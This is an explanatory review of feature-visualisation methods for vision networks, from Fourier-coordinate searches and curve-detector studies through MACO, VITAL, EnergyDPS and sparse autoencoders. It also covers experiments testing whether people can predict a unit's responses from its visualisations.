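F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, and ⊙ multiplies each number in z by its own scale factor. C deals with colour. The red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and chose C to let the search treat its three colour coordinates as independent.

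Suppose s is inversely proportional to frequency. Plain gradient ascent applies s twice, once in the gradient for z and once in converting z back to an image, so a wave ten times finer moves only a hundredth as far for the same gradient in the image. Adam, the step rule they used, roughly equalises the steps in z, so the finer wave moves about a tenth as far. Fine detail can still form, but only if many consecutive steps change it in the same direction.

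The change of coordinates affects which of many good images the search reaches first, but not which image has the highest activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. Their pictures kept improving as they ran the search for exponentially longer, which suggests that the search had not finished. Yet the new coordinates reduced high-frequency noise even without any other constraint. After their usual run of 2,560 steps, a preference for broad shapes and for the colour relations of ImageNet photographs may therefore come partly from the coordinates.

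### Several pictures of one unit

Even a readable picture can be unrepresentative. A unit may respond to several kinds of image, while searches from different random starts often end in similar places. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimise several pictures at once and add a diversity term that rewards them for differing. For each picture they first compute a Gram matrix from the activations of one layer:

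$$G_{i,j}=\sum_{x,y} \mathrm{layer}[x,y,i]\cdot \mathrm{layer}[x,y,j]$$

An entry is large when channels i and j are active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they are, so it describes texture and style more than layout. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between the matrices of every pair of pictures a and b, with each matrix written out as one long list:

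$$C_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

Two pictures with the same mixture of patterns have a similarity of 1, and two whose matrices have no entries in common have a similarity of 0. The search maximises this term together with the unit's activation.

For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, the ordinary search gives a picture with two eyes and edges that curve downwards, which looks like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards, but all of them show fur. The dataset examples are broadly consistent with this, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Someone who had seen only the first picture might conclude that the unit responds to the spoon because it resembles a dog's head.

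The diversity term can also mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that the pressure to make the pictures differ can produce unrelated details, such as eyes. Eyes in one picture of a set are therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. If another picture activates the unit strongly without eyes, that is better evidence that the unit does not need them.

Unit 9 of mixed5a responds to balls. A single optimised image shows one kind of ball, while a set optimised with a diversity term shows several that look quite different. They do not separate neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, because the term rewards any difference between the images, natural or not. Grouping the dataset examples first and optimising one image for each group can give cleaner divisions, but this finds only the kinds of ball that the dataset contains.

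The different balls at least share a name, but the diverse pictures for the polysemantic unit 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the unit without mentioning foxes, which gives some idea of how much the description depends on who interprets the pictures. They also argue that the unit isn't responding to a hidden feature shared by cats and cars, since the pictures show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately.

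When unit 55 fires on a photograph, its visualisation therefore narrows the cause down to a short list. To identify which item on the list made it fire, a researcher has to use attribution on that photograph or cover parts of it. Following a decision through several layers is harder. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

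### Ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) made the fullest comparison between a visualised pattern and a unit's behaviour. They studied ten units in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. They chose curves because curves are easy to draw and only a little more complicated than edges, and few researchers dispute that first-layer filters detect edges. Much of the work concerns a single unit, 3b:379.

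The visualisations always show a curve, even with the diversity term. They also show contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve and short lines at right angles to it, which Cammarata and colleagues call combing. The cause of combing is uncertain. Many real curves have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, but combing may also be a by-product of how the network builds a curve detector. It appears in other networks too, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Cammarata and colleagues describe reading these pictures as a skill, and other researchers later tested how well people can predict a unit's responses from them.

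Unit 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases in the dataset. Cammarata and colleagues sampled images from its whole range, including cases where the weighted sum was negative and the unit did not fire. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualisation, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Images with sums near zero mostly contained straight lines or no curves, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The visualisation shows only the top of this range, but the unit's response weakens roughly as one would expect from it.

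Many of the images that activated the unit most strongly were of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues used attribution. Before negative values are set to zero, the unit's activation is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so multiplying each of those activations by its weight gives its exact contribution. They made a feature visualisation of all the contributions together, which showed the curved parts of the image.

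Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves of the wrong orientation and images without curves. The groups separated clearly by activation, but some images in which Cammarata had seen no curve still activated the unit. Attribution showed faint curves in many of them. This part of the argument is somewhat circular, since it uses feature visualisation to explain away exceptions to a claim that rests partly on feature visualisation.

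Strong activations are also rare. The unit is usually inactive or fires weakly, and the labels are least reliable for weak activations. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each level of activation by its size and how often it occurs. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. They suspect that the rest consists of labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire, but did not show this for all of it.

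Experiments with altered and drawn images gave firmer results. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated a photograph that activated one curve detector, that unit gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation began to fire. Simple drawn curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and the curves that produced the strongest responses matched the visualisation in orientation and curvature. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated the unit most when they roughly followed the preferred curve, and rounding off the corner raised the response further. Straight edges at the right orientation produced a partial response, so the unit is selective for curves but does not respond only to them.

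The weights gave evidence that does not depend on choosing images. Olah and colleagues examined the connections from simpler curve detectors in the layer below. The positive weights from detectors with a similar orientation form the shape of the curve, so the later unit adds up short pieces of curve along its length. Detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places. This arrangement rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next. Olah and colleagues do not understand the role of the many smaller weights.

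If this account of the weights is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by largely the same group, describes a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Its artificial curve units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of sizes and orientations. They handled colour and texture less well, so the account better explains the response of InceptionV1's units to shape than their tolerance of other variation.

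Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on these ten units, but the work took months. They argue that most units need less effort, because a visualisation and a set of dataset examples usually reveal the main function at a glance. Unit 406 of the next layer, mixed4a, shows why both are useful. Its visualisation suggests a detector for upward curves that also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. The dataset examples show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues consider the unit a detector of tilted circles.

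The ten detectors also leave gaps between their preferred orientations, which units that respond to two orientations partly fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers, up to mixed3b. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large set. The autoencoders revealed more curve detectors in the gaps and split some polysemantic units into simpler features. Because the new curve detectors are spread over several units, visualising one unit at a time would have missed them, however good each picture was.

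The drawn curves also showed that changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see moved activations by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues varied only those two properties, and they expected that an attacker who could change every pixel would find much worse weaknesses. They suggested studying adversarial attacks on single units in these early layers, where a researcher can trace every connection back to the pixels.

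## Visualising features of newer vision models, up to DINOv3

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used InceptionV1 to tune a method that searches in Fourier coordinates with small random transformations. This method gives poorer pictures for most later networks, which include deeper convolutional networks, such as the 50-layer ResNet50, and vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then uses an operation called attention to update every patch's list with information from the other patches. A unit in a ViT is one position in these lists, so it has one activation per patch.

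### Too much fine detail

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the older recipe to make ten pictures for each of a ViT's 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, these pictures had much stronger fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. The recipe did not have this effect on VGG or on LeNet, a small early network.

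The recipe's scale factor only slows the growth of fine waves, and Fel and colleagues suspect that in very deep networks these waves eventually build up in the image anyway. Adding more random transformations did not solve the problem. Fel and colleagues' measurement clearly shows the excess of fine detail, but it does not explain why depth would cause it.

The older recipe may still partly work on ViTs, since it seems to show the colours and textures a class unit responds to, though much less of the object's shape. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied a similar search in Fourier coordinates to three convolutional networks and one ViT. The ladybird unit in all four gave red and black spots. The ViT's pictures were more diffuse and had no clear outlines, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to attention combining information from the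 whole image. They judged the pictures by eye.

### MACO: searching only the phases

The Fourier transform gives each wave in an image a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Edges appear where many waves line up. For example, sin x + ⅓ sin 3x is a bump with steep sides and a broad top. Shifting the finer wave by half a cycle gives sin x − ⅓ sin 3x, a narrow peak, although both waves are as strong as before. Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects.

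Their method, Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), therefore fixes the magnitudes r and searches only for the phases φ:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here a is the unit's activation, F⁻¹ turns waves into pixels and τ is a random transformation. The algorithm is short:

1. Average the magnitude of each wave over ImageNet photographs. This gives r, and one calculation serves for every unit.
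2. Start with random phases and convert them, together with r, into an image.
3. Cut out a random part, on average about a quarter of the image, enlarge it and add a little noise.
4. Calculate the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and move the phases along it.
5. Repeat from the conversion into an image, for 256 steps in all.

MACO needs no smoothing penalty because no step can make the fine waves stronger than they are in an average photograph. It also averages the pixel gradients over all steps and makes the picture transparent where the average is small, which hides areas that the search hardly used.

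Fel and colleagues compared 500 class pictures per network with real images of the same classes by measuring distances between their activations. For the ViT, the average distance was 1,097 for MACO and 1,817 for the older method. Other classifiers also gave MACO's pictures the intended label more often. For pictures made for a ResNet, VGG-16 did so for 90% of MACO's and 20% of the older method's. People who had seen MACO's pictures were also better at predicting which of two images would activate a unit more strongly.

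However, more natural pictures came with weaker responses. On another ViT, the full method reached an average class score of 5.1. Without transparency, cropping and noise, the score was 11.7, but the pictures looked much less like photographs. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the magnitudes of natural images. For a unit that responds to fine mesh, for instance, fixed magnitudes limit the fine waves available for both the mesh and the rest of the picture.

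### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

MACO controls the mixture of waves but not how often a pattern appears, and its pictures often repeat the same eye or wing many times. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes an image until its activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the pieces of photographs that activate it most.

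The comparison ignores position. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are (5, 1, 3) for the generated image and (2, 9, 4) for a real one. VITAL matches the values by rank, largest to largest, so the target for the generated image is (9, 2, 4). The loss is the mean squared difference, (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6, and minimising it moves each activation towards its target. With several reference images, VITAL first sorts each image's values and averages the sorted lists. If real dogs produce only a few high values in a channel that responds to eyes, a generated image covered in eyes produces too many, and minimising the loss lowers some of them.

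Matching activations alone would also copy whatever often appears alongside the pattern. For example, a beak unit's reference images may contain grass, which activates grass channels. For units inside the network, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the target unit's activation backwards and divides it among the earlier units that contributed to it. Grass then counts only to the extent that it contributed to the beak unit's response. The full loss sums these differences over the chosen layers and adds small penalties on total variation and the size of the pixel values.

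Görgün and colleagues checked how often the original network gave a picture its intended class. They then ran the same check with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses activation statistics but can only make pictures of whole classes.

| Network | Pictures | Original network correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Older Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% |
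| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet50 | Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | Older Fourier recipe | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-16 | Real photographs | – | 64.8% |

A network can misclassify a picture made to raise one of its own class scores because the search does nothing to keep the other scores down, as with the hartebeest and the impala. MACO's figures are much lower here than the transfer rates Fel and colleagues reported. The networks and settings differ, so it is hard to tell how much of VITAL's lead depends on them.

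People rated VITAL's pictures well above MACO's, but I expect part of that lead comes from the method's design. VITAL's pineapple picture looks like a pineapple partly because its targets came from photographs of pineapples. If every reference image for a unit showed a dog with a tennis ball, the relevance scores would have to separate the dog from the ball, and the picture would be only as good as those scores. A clear picture made using reference images is therefore weaker evidence about the unit than an equally clear one made without them.

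### EnergyDPS: reweighting natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to searching for a single best image in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. In a space with many dimensions, the most probable point can be unlike nearly everything that occurs. For example, if every pixel varies randomly around grey, the most probable single image is plain grey, but a random draw is almost never plain grey. Similarly, an image that maximises activation minus a penalty may be untypical of the images that activate the unit.

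They ask instead how a unit's activation s(x) should change the distribution of natural images, p(x). The new distribution q should have an average activation of at least m and otherwise stay as close to p as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

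The solution multiplies the probability of each image by exp(βs) and divides by a constant Z that makes the total equal 1:

$$q_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)},\qquad Z(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big]$$

To see why, take any other distribution q and measure its divergence from this one. Since log(q_β/p) = βs − log Z, the result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\log Z(\beta)$$

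The left side is never negative, so if q has an average activation of at least m, KL(q‖p) must be at least βm − log Z(β). Only the reweighted distribution reaches this minimum, and it does so when β makes its average activation exactly m. A larger β gives a higher average activation.

Suppose there are only three types of image, with activations 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, their weights are 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.201. Dividing by their sum, 1.345, gives the shares:

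| Activation | Natural share | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Average activation | 0.12 | 0.63 | 2.28 |

A simple cutoff that keeps only images with an activation above 0 leaves a set made up of 90% second-type and 10% third-type images, with an average activation of 1.2. Raising the cutoff just past 1 removes the second type all at once. Reweighting reaches the same average at β ≈ 1.39, with shares of 0.47, 0.19 and 0.34 for the first, second and third types. Its divergence from the natural distribution is 1.02, compared with 2.30 for the cutoff. But almost half of the reweighted images do not activate the unit, so a low β gives a poor picture of what the unit responds to.

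### Drawing the samples

Nobody can list all natural images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model in place of p. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Their method, EnergyDPS, adds a push towards higher activation:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the clean image x̂₀ that the current noisy image xᵢ would lead to.
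3. Pass x̂₀ through the network under study and calculate s(x̂₀).
4. Take the diffusion model's normal step, which gives a slightly less noisy image x′ᵢ₋₁.
5. Add the gradient of the activation, with step size ζᵢ, and repeat until no noise remains:

$$x_{i-1}=x'_{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat{x}_0)$$

Different starting noise gives different images, so the method needs no separate diversity term. The samples only approximate the target distribution. Zhou and colleagues prove that an exact sampler would need a correction at every noise level that is generally impossible to calculate, so they use the gradient in the last step instead. They also stop pushing the activation higher once it passes a chosen cap.

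### Results on DINOv3

DINOv3 is a 2025 vision model that Meta trained on images without labels. Zhou and colleagues used a convolutional version of it, so their main results do not cover vision transformers. They visualised features of a transcoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder, trained on one middle layer. They reduced each feature's activation map to one number by adding 0.3 times its highest value to 0.7 times the average of its positive values.

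They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the prompt of a text-to-image model until its images activate the feature. All three methods reached similar activations on 100 features. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. Four people and two AI models also rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without being told which method had made the pictures.

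| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The human ratings column averages the scores of all four raters. The averages in the paper's main comparison, 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, match those of the first three raters only. EnergyDPS has the highest average either way, and every rater preferred it, but by very different margins. One rater gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02.

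It is also unclear whether the MACO baseline is the original method. Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a search that changes pixels directly, while Fel and colleagues' method searches phases. If Zhou and colleagues' description is accurate, the comparison does not show how EnergyDPS performs against the original MACO.

The quality scores are weak evidence that a picture is faithful to the feature, because a diffusion model is built to produce good-looking images. The scores also depend on the model's training data. When Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on faces, QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The samples moved steadily away from the model's ordinary output as the guidance grew stronger, so images meant to be "as close as possible to natural images" can still be quite far from them. For a feature that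 seems to respond to heart shapes, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images rose from 0.32 without guidance to about 65 at an activation of 16.

At low activations, the samples for one feature showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, often without a ball. At high activations, they always contained a tennis ball, while the background varied. The high-activation samples alone would suggest a ball detector and would not reveal the feature's weaker response to courts.

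In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues also steered the images towards a text description of a great white shark, while keeping the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. The content of the images changed markedly. Images with very different content can evidently activate the same feature about equally, which is a reason not to read too much into any one picture.

EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 48 for the MACO baseline and 217 for DiffExplainer. Zhou and colleagues name the amount of computation it needs as one limitation. The other is that its preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network, which makes EnergyDPS, like the earlier constraints, less useful for studying attacks.

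### Training a sparse autoencoder

Better pictures do not help much if the unit itself responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers different targets for visualisation. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard form. It takes the list of activations x for one patch, calculates a much longer list of features f, and uses them to rebuild x:

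$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The W's are weights and the b's are constants. Training adjusts both to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which encourages most of them to be zero. The vision network does not change.

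Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and the SAE has three features, for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third direction, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second solution, so a pattern that the network spreads over two units becomes one feature. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. The transcoder for DINOv3 keeps the 64 largest features at each position and sets the rest to zero.

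An SAE feature has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so all the methods for visualising units can also target it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the approach to image generators by adapting the optimisation to the compressed images and repeated noise-removal steps that such models use. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that a feature in an early ViT layer may fire on a single patch, so a whole dataset photograph reveals little about it. Showing only the patches that activated the feature works better.

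Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that fired on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature they found in DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, also fired on Brazilian images. But the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps, so "Brazil" would have been the wrong label for it.

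An SAE also lets researchers test whether a feature affects the output, which visualisation alone cannot show. Stevens and colleagues change one feature's value, rebuild the activations, add back what the SAE failed to rebuild, and pass the result to the rest of the model. Changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species, and suppressing a "sand" feature removed sand from a model's map of a scene while leaving other objects in place.

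### Are SAE features easier to interpret?

Zhou and colleagues ran a pilot on DINOv3 with 100 randomly chosen neurons and 100 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. EnergyDPS generated four images for each, and GPT-5.4 rated how clearly the four images showed a single concept. SAE features scored 2.90 on average and neurons 2.24. The threshold for success was a score above 2.5, which 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons met.

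The difference is large, as expected if many neurons are polysemantic. But the only rater was an AI model, and it was given only generated pictures. A high score means that these pictures have something in common, which may not be what the feature responds to in photographs.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested a feature's description by using it to predict the feature's activations. They divided each image into 16 squares and had a model caption every square. They gave a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature, and it described what the images had in common. It then used the description to predict the activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

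Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three designs, three vision models and three sets of photographs. All of them rebuilt the activations well, explaining at least 89% of the variation. The average prediction score never exceeded 0.43. They compared this score with six common measures of SAE quality, including sparsity and the similarity between feature directions. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what theory predicts. For example, sparser SAEs had feature directions that overlapped more. The prediction score did not correlate strongly with any of the six measures.

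This is good evidence against relying on any one of these measures, but weaker evidence against SAE features themselves. A low prediction score can also result from vague captions. The check against people used only two features and 14 images, and its correlation of 0.62 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The SAEs were also not all very sparse. One design had about half its features active at a time, while the sparsest had under 1% active and achieved the highest prediction score.

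Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoided captions by using photographs in which people had already marked attributes or objects. For each attribute, such as a striped belly, they looked for up to three features that together fired on the right photographs. They then used an image editor to change only one thing in an image, such as giving a bird a spotted breast instead of a plain one, or removing an umbrella from a street scene. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of these plain-to-spotted edits and the "plain" features switch off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

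Both tests clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones with random weights, but some established measures did not. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's top images are, hardly differed between the two, and another measure was higher for the untrained SAE. This may partly explain the disagreement Chiaburu and colleagues found, since the monosemanticity score was one of their six measures.

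Klotz and colleagues varied the number of features from 128 to 4,096. On the bird photographs, SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features matched the human labels better as the number of features rose to 2,048. Their response to the edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger set has more features that happen to fire on the right photographs, perhaps because of a background that often accompanies the attribute. On the street scenes and other everyday photographs, three of the four designs also responded less well to edits at the largest sizes, while the fourth kept improving up to 2,048.

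They recommend a moderate number of features, but the best number probably depends on the images and on how finely people have labelled them. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features, six times the largest number in these tests, and trained on patches of ImageNet photographs instead of whole-image summaries. The edited pairs are useful with any number of features. For example, if a feature's visualisation seems to show a spotted breast, editing an image of a bird with a spotted breast to make the breast plain should switch the feature off.

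## Whether people can predict a unit from its visualisation

If a visualisation explains what a unit does, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Until 2020, most researchers judged their visualisations by eye. That year, a group in Tübingen began testing whether other people could use them to make such predictions.

### Choosing between two photographs

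In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, using synthetic images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In each trial, a participant had to choose which of two ImageNet photographs activated a unit more strongly. The photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. In two of the three conditions, the screen also showed nine reference images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. These references were synthetic in one condition and photographs in the other.

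Ten people took part in the first experiment, in which Borowski and colleagues included reference photographs only as a simple baseline. Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, and were close to chance without references. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number and kind of references:

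| References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The last row uses the same setup as the first experiment, but the score for synthetic images is ten points lower, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Experts did no better than lay people. Units chosen for their clear-looking visualisations gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that published pictures don't badly misrepresent units in general.

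Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not say how the participants had done it.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units respond to natural images. This reasonably defends the comparison but does not explain why the photographs did better. A participant might match one dog photograph to another without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or to the tennis ball in its mouth.

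### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which such matching should help less. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so chance accuracy was again 50%.

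If the unit responds to tennis balls, one copy of a photograph of a dog with a ball might hide the ball, and the other might hide the dog's head. The task therefore tests whether synthetic images show what causes a response, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed was the main advantage of such images.

The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers. Each of its five conditions had 50 people who passed the quality checks, and each person answered 18 main trials. People were right 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with nine synthetic images. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with nine photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Accuracy was significantly higher with each of the four kinds of reference than with none, but did not differ significantly between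 the four.

Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the crowdworkers' low scores. The scores were low partly because some trials were very hard. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, and it varied widely between units. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of the relevant pattern. These difficulties applied equally to every condition, but a hard task can make real differences between conditions harder to detect.

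Without references, people guessed correctly 60% of the time. Two simple rules that ignore the unit did slightly better, at 63%. One was to choose the copy in which the main object remained visible, and the other was to choose the copy whose square covered the plainer area. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, defines explanation utility as accuracy with an explanation minus accuracy without one. By this definition, the utility of synthetic images was about 7 percentage points in this task, compared with roughly 32 in the first two-photograph experiment.

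The photographs also lost their lead. Both choices in this task come from the same photograph, so people cannot tell them apart by overall resemblance to a reference. The lost lead fits the suspicion that resemblance accounted for much of the photographs' success in the earlier task. It does not show that the two kinds of reference are equally good in general, and Zimmermann and colleagues confirmed with crowdworkers that photographs still worked better in the earlier task.

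### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the two-photograph task again to test whether units in newer and larger networks are easier to understand. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. They chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

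The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. Two others had been trained on 400 million images with captions. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. ResNet-50 reached 83%, and one of the vision transformers reached 80%. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were somewhat harder, though most differences between networks were not significant.

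Synthetic references gave lower scores than photographs for all seven networks on which Zimmermann and colleagues tested them. They left out the two vision transformers because they knew of no visualisation method they trusted for those networks. Poor settings could have lowered the synthetic images' scores, since researchers had tuned the usual method on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term separately for each unit, using the strongest diversity term at which the images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph did. They could not retune everything, and Fel and colleagues' later measurements suggest that the method has deeper problems with newer networks.

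With synthetic references, people predicted the units of the robust ResNet-50, which was trained on adversarial images, much better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. The robust network's score in this condition was also significantly higher than that of every other network except InceptionV1. Robust training evidently makes the synthetic images more informative as well as clearer, but photographs were far more helpful even for this network.

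People could also judge whether their own answers were right better with photographs than with synthetic images. With photographs, confident answers were right more often than unconfident ones for almost all networks, but with synthetic images this was true of at most two. Participants misled by a synthetic image would therefore often not have noticed.

The scores depended heavily on the choice of test photographs. For ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but used less extreme test photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of ImageNet does, but accuracy with synthetic references fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs as references also fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

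This test might be unfair if moderately activating photographs contained a different pattern from the strongest ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations of each of 15 InceptionV1 units formed one smooth distribution, with no separate peak for the strongest images. But a smooth distribution doesn't rule out two patterns, because their activations can overlap. In Zhou and colleagues' DINOv3 example, a feature responded more strongly to tennis balls than to tennis courts. Participants who had seen only the strongest images for such a feature would have had no reason to pick a court. Whether or not the patterns differed, the references did not prepare participants for most of what the unit does.

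Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the 50% chance level is also misleading. In a control experiment, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the weakly activating references to rule out one answer. If those references show corn, for instance, the test photograph with corn is probably the weakly activating one.

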